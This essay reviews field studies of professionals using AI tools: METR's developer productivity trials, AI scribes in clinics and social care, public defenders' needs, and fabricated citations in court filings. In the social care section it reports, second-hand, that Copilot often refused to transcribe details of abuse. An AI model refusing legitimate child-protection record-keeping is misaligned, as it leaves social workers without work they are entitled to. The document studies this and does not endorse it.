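The study covers a single company and did not follow a similar one without AI, so it cannot show how much of the strain came from the tools and how much from working at a technology company in 2025. It is also unclear how much an assistant could do to reduce the strain. Ye mainly proposes changes for employers to make, such as a pause before major decisions and protected time for concentration. She also suggests that teams handle non-urgent AI outputs in batches. An assistant could help by holding finished results until the user reaches a stopping point, but the researchers did not test this.

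A study in Paris found a related burden on a smaller scale. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight master's students for seven months while the students held jobs such as legal intern and research assistant. They met the students regularly away from the workplace and collected more than 600 of their conversations with language models. "Configuration work" is their term for the effort of making a general-purpose system usable for a particular job. The students had to break their work into pieces the model could handle and fit prompting, checking and correcting around their other work. As the models took over repetitive tasks, the students spent more time moving outputs around, which gave them less of a sense of accomplishment.

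### What carries over from earlier tools

Researchers were studying AI in workplaces well before ChatGPT. The tools then made predictions, such as the probability that a scan showed cancer, and professionals decided how to use those predictions. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three radiology departments at a large American hospital that used AI to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and assess bone age. In all three, the AI results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

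Only the lung cancer specialists regularly combined the AI's results with their own. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they knew, which took time they could hardly spare. In the other two departments, the radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its answer without much thought.

The lack of reasons has changed most, since a programmer can now ask an assistant why it made a change, read the code and run it. But professionals still need an independent way to check what the AI produced, and reasons do not always provide one. One of the shadowed doctors in Toronto described finding a statement in a note that he or she could not remember hearing. The doctor thought it was "50/50" whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up. The doctor could settle this with a link to the right moment in a recording, but not with an explanation from the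 scribe.

The radiologists also show why researchers have to be careful with records of what professionals accepted. A radiologist who tested a result and one who accepted it without testing it may leave the same final report, though an observer could tell the difference.

Anichini and Natali (2024) studied radiologists using two tools that detect abnormalities. They argue that judging such tools only by whether human or machine performs better misses the social, tacit and emotional sides of reading an image. Raters' comparisons of two AI answers miss much the same things.

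Research on child welfare agencies that have used algorithms to help assess risk to children suggests that the organisation affects how workers make decisions. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues studied how workers used such tools and what difficulties they had. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that most research on people and AI takes place in laboratories or with crowd workers, and that only ethnography, long-term study from inside a workplace, can fully show how pressure from the organisation and shortages of time and money shape decisions. These pressures matter just as much with AI assistants. One of the Toronto doctors, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed 2 to 5 minutes of a 10 to 15 minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient and get consent. A tool meant to save time could therefore take up a third of the appointment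 before the doctor started using it.

### When professionals misjudge the help they get

Asking professionals whether AI helps them is much cheaper than watching them work, but their answers can be wrong. The best-known evidence of this is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established software projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that they already intended to do, each taking about two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most developers who used it worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

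Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a 20% reduction.

The developers reported their own hours for each task, so the trial does not show that self-reports are always useless. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others. But they could not judge the effect of the AI, probably because nobody does the same task twice, once with help and once without. The researchers could estimate that effect by comparing the two randomly chosen groups of tasks. A developer who rated the assistant at the end of the trial would have given it credit for time it had not saved.

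Becker and colleagues also had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to find out how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and apparently doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and all the developers said they had to modify it.

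The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, though they warn against relying on any one of them. One was the developers' undocumented knowledge of their projects. A developer said that an AI behaved like a new contributor and did not pick the right place to make an edit. Another said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The model did not know this, and the developer found such things very hard to convey. In a preliminary test, agents working alone on some of the same projects often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules, which someone judging only whether the code worked would have missed.

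The 19% slowdown was measured among experts working on code they knew extremely well, though many people have repeated it as a general fact about AI and programming. The slowdown seemed to be worse on the tasks the developers found most familiar. The tools have also changed. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they lean toward a speedup.

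| Group | Estimated change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval or equivalent range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates. Some developers would not join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. In *Assessing heterogeneity in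 METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that AI would have helped most on the missing tasks.

Later evidence also points to a speedup but doesn't settle its size. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff estimated the smallest increase in value, possibly because they had the first trial in mind. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Other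 METR staff disagree with him. Epoch AI, a research group, examined OpenAI's public Codex project and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

AI therefore probably speeds up experienced developers now, and the 2025 slowdown should not be used to describe current tools. The gap between belief and measurement is still a problem, though, because much of the newer evidence for large gains comes from people's own estimates. In the May survey, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial was under way that month, and the developers in it were just as confident even though AI was slowing them down.

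### Who lets a researcher watch

All of these studies depended on people who agreed to take part, and some kinds of work are easier to show to a stranger than others. Huang, Reyna and colleagues struggled to find developers who were free to share their employer's work. In Toronto, the researchers left the room whenever a patient refused to have them there or the doctor decided not to use the scribe. Some doctors said they did not mention the scribe at all in very sensitive appointments. Knowing when to leave the scribe off is part of using it well, and the observers could learn how doctors made that decision only by asking afterwards.

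Alcaras and Ricci note that many workers use language models without their managers' approval and hide it or play it down, partly because colleagues may consider it lazy or unethical. This is one reason Alcaras and Ricci held their meetings outside the workplace. Surveys can reach these workers but reveal little about how they use the models. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study of unofficial AI use, 357 physicians wrote about their purposes and worries but rarely described how they prompted the AI or checked its answers.

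The studies are also small, and most of the tools in them are out of date.

| Study | People observed | Time observed | Period and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, developers | 13 | 45 minutes each | August–October 2025; coding agents using mainly Claude Sonnet and GPT models |
| Huang and colleagues, family doctors | 5 in clinic | Up to 4 hours each | September–November 2024; several commercial scribes |
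| Tan and colleagues | 9 clinicians | Two clinic sessions each | December 2024–May 2025; a scribe using GPT-4o |
| Ranganathan and Ye | Staff of one company | Two days a week for eight months | April–December 2025; various AI tools |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | 143 hours of labelled recordings | February–June 2025; mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |

Some of the findings will go out of date faster than others. The Toronto researchers expect transcription mistakes to matter less as models improve, but they expect pointing and other silent communication to remain a problem for any tool that only listens. Huang, Reyna and colleagues think that better agents may reduce the need to read every line, but that developers of production software will still want to supervise the work. Researchers will need to repeat counts of errors or minutes saved with each generation of tools. There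 is less need to repeat an observation like the one about the open file, because one developer's irritation was enough to reveal the norm, and a larger study would mainly show how often agents break it.

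## Interviews with social workers and caseworkers

Few families in a child protection inquiry would want a researcher present, so much of the evidence about AI scribes in social work comes from interviewing the workers afterwards. The main British study is *Scribe and Prejudice?*, released in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation focused on legal rights to care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar on children's social care. He said that most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools with adults or children. The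 others were senior managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and experts from industry and universities.

Some of the councils used Magic Notes, a scribe sold to social services, and others used Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot. The worker typically records the conversation on a phone, corrects the tool's draft, which often follows a council template, and copies it into the case system. These tools have spread quickly, and 85 local authorities were using one in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article named after the report and written by the Institute's associate director (Parker, 2026). Parker says councils want them because social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they are meant to help.

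### What the workers gained

Almost everyone agreed that the tools saved time, but the amounts varied widely. Some social workers told Bruff's team that they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others said they saved two or three minutes here and there. Several had begun to finish work at five for the first time in years. One person quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* said, "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend." Neurodivergent staff, for whom paperwork had been a particular obstacle, found the tools especially helpful.

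Workers also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. One used the time she saved to message children on WhatsApp and ask how school had been, which was more contact than the law required.

This enthusiasm is limited to certain uses of AI. The British social workers interviewed by Wassall and Zilka (2024) were all averse to algorithmic systems that make or guide decisions about cases, but they were interested in other uses of AI, provided that developers involved them in the design. A scribe seems to be acceptable because it only does the writing. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of his council's scribe as "a Dictaphone and a typist".

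An AI scribe is only partly like a typist taking dictation, because it also selects what to include, what to put first and which words to use. Social workers form some of their professional judgment while making those choices themselves, and a few interviewees worried that the tools were taking away both their judgment and their voice.

Employers largely determine what happens to the saved time. Bruff described one council that had bought a scribe to clear its backlog. Its social workers were disappointed to be handling many more cases over the same long hours. At another council, which wanted to improve work-life balance, staff were delighted to log off at five but did not report better conversations with clients. One manager wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

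Official figures can hide this difference. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the time for writing up an adult's care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. It also cut the assessment conversation itself from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which the department counts as another saving. Perhaps typing had slowed the conversation, but workers mainly hoped the tools would give them more time with people, so an hour less with the person is not obviously an improvement.

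### What they took out of the drafts

Even the most enthusiastic interviewees had found errors. In the most serious case, a draft stated that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the statement before it reached the council's system. She told the researchers that missing it could have had consequences "further on down the road". A rater with the transcript could also have caught this error.

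Wrong names are harder for an outside rater to catch. Some drafts misspelled people's names, and others named the wrong person. Morgan called a wrong name on a formal record "a cardinal sin" and pointed out that a name like Niamh has at least four spellings. A rater would have only the transcript to check against, which comes from the same tool and may contain the same misspelling.

Other drafts contained true but irrelevant details. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or someone's pets, when what mattered was that the parents were having intense arguments at home and the child found them distressing. One interviewee had seen a child's file that included somebody talking about their cat. Morgan's experience suggests that the choice of template causes part of this problem. When he uses the template for general meetings, he gets a chatty note that includes the weather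 and the football. The template for formal supervision leaves those out. A rater would therefore need to know what a document is for to judge whether such remarks belong in it.

The complaints about wording were stronger. One social worker said it was horrific how her tool referred to children in her care, and that she spent a lot of time correcting it. Professional Social Work Magazine reports that others found the drafts "very academic and very formal" or "not as person-centred". Person-centred writing describes someone as an individual with their own view, in words they might recognise. To take an invented example, a scribe might write, "Child presents with anxiety secondary to parental conflict", where a person-centred version would be, "Ella told me she hides in her room when Mum and Dad shout." The first version sounds more professional, and many raters outside the field would probably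 choose it.

This norm exists partly because the child may one day read the file. Adults who were in care often know little about why they were moved or who made the decision, and the record may be the best account they can get. Morgan calls it a record of somebody's life, and thinks his council's new notes will give people who ask for their files a fuller picture of their early years. The file may also help them seek redress if something went wrong. The formal sentence about Ella might satisfy a family court but not Ella herself, if she reads it at 30.

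Bruff was careful not to present person-centred wording as a settled rule. Social workers are still debating what good recording looks like, and some are campaigning for this style. Even if one group has the better argument, a developer who trained a scribe on that group's complaints would be taking its side in the debate.

To guide the tool's wording, Morgan's council gave Beam, the company behind Magic Notes, 10 or 20 anonymised case notes that it considered very good, and the tool uses them as a model. Morgan warned that asking for a general case note is more likely to produce stigmatising language. He offered no measured comparison, but examples suit a norm that people find easier to recognise than to state.

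In *AI in Social Care*, written for the youth council of a British child health research centre, Patel reports that a social worker in the Institute's study found that Copilot often would not transcribe details of abuse because of its safety guardrails. In child protection, those details are often the reason for making the record. The evidence for these refusals is a single second-hand account, and they may have come from a separate filter rather than from training on ratings. But ratings could easily encourage the same behaviour. The analysis of Anthropic's early dataset showed that raters preferred refusals of violent requests, and someone who sees a graphic description of abuse without its context might reasonably prefer a refusal too.

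### When the recorder should stay off

Social workers also described situations in which they would not record. Those working with adults said they would not use a scribe with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because being recorded would distress the person. Some children had bad memories of recorded police interviews and were uneasy with a device in the room. In a crisis, when tempers were high and something had to happen quickly, discussing consent was hard and not much use.

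Some workers found ways around the problem. If a person did not want to be recorded, the social worker might drive away and dictate her own account of the visit to the AI scribe in the car. The scribe then drafted from an account in which she had already decided what mattered and what to leave out, rather than from a recording. Other workers recorded a meeting but wrote the report themselves, and many preferred to save the scribe for meetings with other professionals.

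Councils disagree about where recording is safe. Some ban scribes from statutory work, which covers assessments and inquiries required by law, such as those into a child's safety or an adult's capacity to make decisions. But Morgan began his council's pilot in the adult protection team partly because its work was statutory and complex. Some police forces prohibit AI recording in joint meetings with social workers and children, while others allow it. As a result, according to CASCAIDr, frontline workers often make these ethical and legal judgments themselves, without consistent guidance.

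There is no obvious way to capture a decision not to record in preference pairs, because somebody has already made the recording by the time a rater sees two drafts. A developer using only ratings could at best describe a situation and ask whether a scribe should be on, but it would first have to know which situations to ask about, and the interviews provide some of these.

Bruff and Morgan both said that families rarely objected to being recorded. Morgan added that the refusals his staff met came from parents or carers, and that children may go along with recording because of the imbalance of power. A child's failure to object is therefore weak evidence of consent.

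### Who checks the record and who answers for it

Every council in the study expected a social worker to check the draft before it became an official record, but the interviewees had very different ideas of what checking involved. Some went through the draft line by line to make sure it reflected their conversation with the child, and took so long that they saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system.

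Reported time savings depend partly on how much workers check the AI's drafts. Suppose that writing up a visit by hand takes an hour. A worker who skims the AI draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes, while a colleague who checks it for an hour saves nothing. If a council measures only hours saved, the less careful worker's result looks better. Most of the councils' evaluations focused on efficiency. One social worker recalled that her team talked more often about how much time the tool had saved than about quality.

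Interviewees accepted responsibility for the result. *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley's summary for the Probation Institute, quotes the report's finding that "social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". This fits the profession's ethics and is also practical, because the worker was usually the only person from the council in the room. But it means that a worker who misses an error by the AI scribe can face professional or legal trouble. Lawyers have a similar duty to verify what an AI drafts for them.

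Some errors are impossible to catch by checking one draft at a time. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. If a tool described women's needs a little less seriously than men's, each note might look reasonable to the social worker who signs it. The pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of notes, which the council or the developer could do. Parker also argues that councils should protect the time scribes save so that workers can spend some of it on checking, instead of absorbing all of it as an efficiency gain.

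A tool's design can make workers more or less likely to check its text. Magic Notes does not put text into Dumfries and Galloway's case system, and Morgan said he would refuse to use that function if the company added it. Some other councils are considering software to automate the transfer. Copying the text by hand gives the worker another chance to read it, though a rater or a tired social worker might well prefer automatic filing. Morgan also has managers check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though an AI wrote them. He accepts that a worker may at first have to rewrite whole drafts, which may take as long as writing the record herself.

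On 20 November 2026 the government issued its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England, which is not legally binding. Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said in the announcement that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI. That shifts some of the burden from the individual, at least in principle. In an earlier study by the profession's regulator, Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, participants debated whether detailed instructions might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice. If a worker follows an official checking procedure and still misses a statement the AI invented, it is less clear who should answer for it.

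### Whose preferences count

A council buys the AI note-taking tool and a social worker uses it, but the record is about someone else. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed people closer to that person's position. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through the survey company Prolific and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had been through a social care needs assessment, and a tenth had been through one themselves.

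Each carer read about Alex, a person with mobility problems who becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what help Alex needs. The researchers randomly assigned each carer to one of three versions. In the first, the social worker typed notes on a laptop and reviewed them afterwards. In the second, an AI tool recorded and summarised the conversation, and she checked and corrected the summary. In the third, she used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then judged how fair the process was on nine measures. The table gives five of these, as the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

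| The process… | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| saw Alex as an individual and not merely a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |

Checking made a large difference. On six of the nine measures, including the first three in the table, the carers rated the checked AI summary about as fair as typed notes, and the gaps were not statistically significant. But they were still concerned about privacy and still felt that the process treated Alex as a case.

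The checked version described a social worker who made sure that the summary "accurately reflected what was discussed". Some interviewees did this, but a two-minute skim falls between the second and third versions. Councils therefore can't assume that carers who approved of checked summaries would also approve of what council staff do in practice.

Workers and carers also differed over privacy. The workers Bruff interviewed named data protection as the biggest risk to the people they cared for, but they mostly assumed that the council or the developer was handling it and concentrated on checking the text. The carers marked the process down for privacy even when the text was right. A developer that learned only from social workers' corrections would probably learn a lot about wording and very little about privacy, because editing a note doesn't undo the recording.

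Meers and colleagues also analysed nearly 46,000 words of comments and sorted the attitudes expressed into four types. Enthusiasts expected the tools to improve assessments, for example by letting the social worker concentrate on the person. Cautious adopters, the largest group according to Meers's talk at the webinar, accepted the tools on certain conditions. Pragmatists disliked them but thought overstretched services had little choice. The resistant thought AI unsuitable for social care in particular, often because it could not pick up tone or emotion.

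Many of the cautious adopters wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and be able to correct it. That person knows things that neither a rater nor the social worker does. If a mother's sarcasm is lost in the transcript, for example, only she knows for certain what she meant. She might also dispute a passage that is accurate but unwelcome, so a council could not accept every correction. It could, however, keep her objection alongside the worker's account.

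The carers in the experiment were not a representative sample, and they were judging an invented person's assessment where, as with raters, nothing depended on the outcome. But this setup, unlike interviews, let the researchers randomly assign which version each carer read, so the gap between the second and third columns must come almost entirely from the mention of checking. Outsiders' judgments can be very informative when researchers ask about the right thing, and here they asked about the whole process, not for a comparison of two pieces of text.

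### Reasons without error rates

No interviewee told the Institute's researchers that AI errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen them in colleagues' records. Social workers correct the errors they notice in their own drafts and cannot report the ones they miss, which is a simpler explanation than a greater willingness to criticise others. Interviews will therefore undercount the errors that matter most, and Bruff acknowledged that nobody could say how often they occur across the care system.

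The reported time savings call for similar caution. Programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and social workers are no better able to judge how long a report would have taken without AI. Their accounts of finishing work at five are more convincing than their estimates of the percentage of time saved, because people know what time they stopped work.

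A study in Austrian nursing homes comes closer to measuring errors. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes how researchers spent 15 months designing an AI scribe with 24 care workers and 19 residents. They tested it on four staged conversations, then on 40 recordings of real care. Every summary contained something useful for the record and something inaccurate or irrelevant. The prototype may have been weaker than the commercial tools in Britain, and the count does not separate false statements from harmless remarks. Still, the result suggests that the errors the British interviewees described are not rare.

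The Austrian researchers also found that some requirements, such as those about privacy and autonomy, emerged only in real use, even though care workers and residents had taken part throughout the design. People cannot easily say what they will need from a tool before they have used it at work. This is a reason to interview people after they have used a scribe on real cases, as the Institute did, and to be cautious about requirements gathered in a workshop.

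Interviews are much better at establishing reasons. The edits made by the worker who called the language horrific might look like a preference for a simpler style, but she could explain that the tool's language was disrespectful to children. A single credible account of invented suicidal thoughts in a note also gives a developer enough reason to test for them, even though it doesn't show how often they appear.

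To find out, somebody would have to compare a large sample of signed notes with the original recordings, and ideally do the same for notes that social workers wrote by hand. Parker points out that a scribe may, despite its errors, do as well as an overstretched social worker writing from memory. Comparing each draft with its signed version, as researchers have done with medical scribes, would show what workers corrected but not what they missed. Finding the missed errors requires the recording or its full transcript, which Dumfries and Galloway Council has Beam delete after 90 days at most. This protects families' privacy but leaves little time for an audit.

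## Interviews with lawyers, and the record of court cases

Court decisions show some failures that lawyers would not mention in an interview, or would not know about. When a lawyer misses an error in an AI draft, the draft goes to an opponent who has every reason to look for errors, and sometimes to a judge who writes about the error in a public decision. A similar error in a social worker's file usually goes unnoticed.

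### What public defenders would hand over

Public defenders represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former public defenders, six of them now law professors, and an investigator in a defender's office. They gave participants realistic case facts, watched how they spotted legal issues and built a defence, and then asked open questions. The researchers later extended the study to March 2026.

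Recruitment was hard. The team wrote personally to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied, and the university did not allow payments to government employees. Professors were the most willing, so the sample probably underrepresents the defenders with the heaviest caseloads. All the participants had tried AI, but 59% had never used it professionally, so many of their answers describe expectations rather than experience.

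The researchers had planned to ask mainly about legal research, the focus of most discussion of legal AI. The first interviews showed that research and writing were a fairly small part of the job, so the team rewrote its questions to cover five areas.

| Area | What interviewees would give to AI | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcribing recordings, finding a moment in a video, removing duplicate records | Working out what the evidence means |
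| Research and writing | Surveys of the law, a way into a new topic, edits for clarity | Checking the sources, most of the writing |
| Clients | Rewording letters in plainer language | Building trust, asking about painful subjects |
| Courtroom | Help with preparing cross-examinations and statements | Arguing before the judge and jury |
| Strategy | Listing options with their pros and cons | Choosing, with the client and colleagues |

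Sixteen of the 17 lawyers were eager for help with evidence. One described receiving 12 hours of video, about 10 of which had nothing to do with the crime. Another wanted to ask an assistant to find the moment when an officer reads the defendant his rights. A developer who collected ratings only on legal research questions would have improved the assistant at a task that takes these lawyers less time than reviewing evidence.

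A timestamp is useful partly because it lets the lawyer go straight to that moment in the video and check it, but it does not show that the AI found everything. Cheong and colleagues point out that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, whereas checking whether an AI flagged the right events in 200 hours of video is a completely different burden.

### What counts as a good answer in a defender's office

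Every participant's main concern was confidentiality. They would not enter anything that identified a client unless their office had approved the system or it had passed a strict confidentiality review. One wanted to give the tool as much information as possible to get better answers, but could not. Some prosecutors also hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that name informants, only if the defence agrees not to put them into an AI system, which rules out even using AI to transcribe them. A weaker model running on the office's own computers might be more useful than the best commercial one, but a rater who compares two answers does not learn where the client's information went.

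One lawyer who takes public defence cases under contract could not afford Westlaw, one of the two main American legal databases, and relied on a free one. That lawyer would have trouble checking a citation to a case that only the expensive databases carry, however relevant it was.

Defenders also owe loyalty to their clients, so a balanced answer is not always the most useful one. One participant imagined asking how every state treats a particular insanity plea, to argue that their own state was the outlier. Loyalty also affects how defenders read evidence. Police reports help them decide which footage to watch, but participants warned that the reports can be incomplete or biased. A summary that follows the report faithfully could repeat the prosecution's version of events.

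Good advice on pleading guilty depends heavily on local practice. According to one defender, people charged with minor offences in Washington, D.C. have almost no reason to accept a plea bargain unless they are accumulating convictions, because the immediate penalties are small and a guilty plea leaves a lasting record. A general rater might well prefer an answer that recommends a plea to avoid the risk of a trial. The client also has a say in the strategy, and may reject the option that seems best in theory.

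Defenders learn some of the most important facts only because a client trusts them. One participant described a client who grew up in a home where his father beat his mother. Knowing this allowed the judge to consider a sentence of 3 to 5 years instead of 5 to 10. The same participant said people do not want to tell a computer their darkest secrets.

### Lawyers in other kinds of practice

Two further sets of interviews cover a wider range of legal work. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 legal professionals, including company lawyers, law firm associates and academics, who averaged 16.5 years in the profession. Twenty of them used commercial AI assistants. The researchers demonstrated three prototypes to prompt ideas. One turned less important words grey, another lined up similar sentences from many documents,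 and the third showed writers how others had phrased a similar passage. The demonstrations used computer science papers, so the study is better evidence of how lawyers work than of how well the tools would serve them.

Justin Curl, then a Harvard law student, spoke with 10 lawyers at seven large American firms. In *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, he describes lawyers who had tested AI tools and could name tasks where the tools helped, but who often used them less than they thought their colleagues should.

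None of these researchers watched lawyers use AI on real cases, and studies that do so seem to be very scarce. Confidentiality probably explains part of the shortage, since lawyers cannot easily let a stranger watch them work on a client's case. The closest earlier example is from 2024, when Chien and Kim gave legal aid staff a month's access to AI tools. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that 90% of respondents in that study said they had become more productive and 75% intended to continue using the tools. Those tools are now old, and the productivity figure is self-reported. For their own study, Kieslich and colleagues asked lawyers and members of the public to write stories about the future of legal AI.

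### Behaviours a general rater might not reward

A lawyer can check a citation much faster if it comes with the exact words it relies on. One senior associate told Curl that he had a junior colleague double-check an analysis from Microsoft's Copilot, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved. Other lawyers had learned to ask AI tools for direct quotes, which they could find in the source with a text search. Participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues similarly wanted to click through to where a passage came from.

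An AI tool may cite a real case that does not support its answer. A public defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The AI tools in the big legal databases might give a reasonable-sounding answer but misstate the case they cite. A rater without access to the case could not notice the error, and might find an answer with long quotations more tiring to read.

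Lawyers also reuse old text. Public defenders usually draft motions from templates or earlier motions that circulate in their office, and 13 of the 22 professionals in the other study described adapting standard templates or similar past documents. The third prototype prevented copying, which is a sensible precaution against plagiarism in academic writing, but two participants objected that lawyers at firms and in commercial contracting are expected to borrow language and change it as little as possible. Others wanted a tool to flag any clause that departed from precedent. A rater might prefer a clause in fresh, simple English, but a contract lawyer would have to check whether the new wording changed the meaning.

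One of the two added that associates have to match the preferences of different partners. Even an expert rater from another firm would not know those preferences, so an AI assistant would need the firm's own documents to learn them.

A legal answer also has to apply the law of the right place and time. Swoopes and colleagues heard complaints about outdated interpretations, and some participants specified the jurisdiction when they asked for a draft. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, cites a judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, such as ignoring decisions that bind the court. If an answer stated which jurisdiction's law it applied and how recent that law was, a lawyer could catch such mistakes sooner. This remedy is an inference from the complaints, and no interviewee is on record as asking for it.

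The missing decision may also be one that hurts the client. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* (2026) quotes a federal appellate judge's list of conduct that earns lawyers a public rebuke. The list includes citing cases that an AI made up and the "ostrich-like tactic" of ignoring adverse precedent. A brief that omits an adverse case may seem more confident and persuasive. A rater who did not know the case existed would probably prefer that brief, but the lawyer needs to know about the case before the other side raises it.

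Finally, lawyers want to see where a draft has made a decision for them. An associate told Curl that AI was "great for the first and last pass at things". Between those passes, lawyers choose which arguments to make, and they cannot properly judge an AI's choice unless they have mastered the subject. Summaries raise the same problem. "I don't know what got left out," one of the 22 professionals said. Ten preferred the prototype that greyed out text to an AI summary, because the full wording stayed on the page, while four preferred the summary. One of those four thought greying out any part of a legal text was useless, because a case can depend on small words, such as "must" rather than "may".

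An assistant could meet this need by listing the arguments it had considered and rejected, or by marking a point as one for the client to decide. But raters in one early dataset penalised answers that expressed uncertainty, and they might penalise this too. How much of it lawyers will need is also open to dispute. In a comment on Curl's article, an appellate lawyer with 30 years' experience said the interviewees were underestimating how well the best models could reason about complicated legal problems. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that performance on legal research and reasoning has improved substantially, but that reliability is still limited on demanding, multi-step work. Better reasoning would leave fewer bad choices hidden in a draft, though it would not reveal what a particular client wanted.

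### Fabricated citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, made fabricated citations notorious. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, citing their false statements to the court as well as the original error.

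The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions from around the world, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which includes false quotations and misdescriptions of real cases as well as invented ones. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Cheong and colleagues counted 1,345 in April 2026. By 10 October the list had reached 2,184, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and Williams gives a slightly later total of more than 2,293.

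Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, or how many contained errors that went unnoticed, so these numbers don't measure how unreliable AI or lawyers are, though they are often read that way. The list may be growing because AI makes more mistakes, because more people use it, or because courts have learned what to look for. Many of the people on it are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American cases in October, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classes 64% of them as involving people without a lawyer, but warns that this does not establish which group makes more errors.

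Comparisons between lawyers need the same caution. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She links this to heavy workloads and a lack of support, which fits what the public defenders said about resources. But small practices make up much of the American profession, and a large firm may catch more of its errors before filing.

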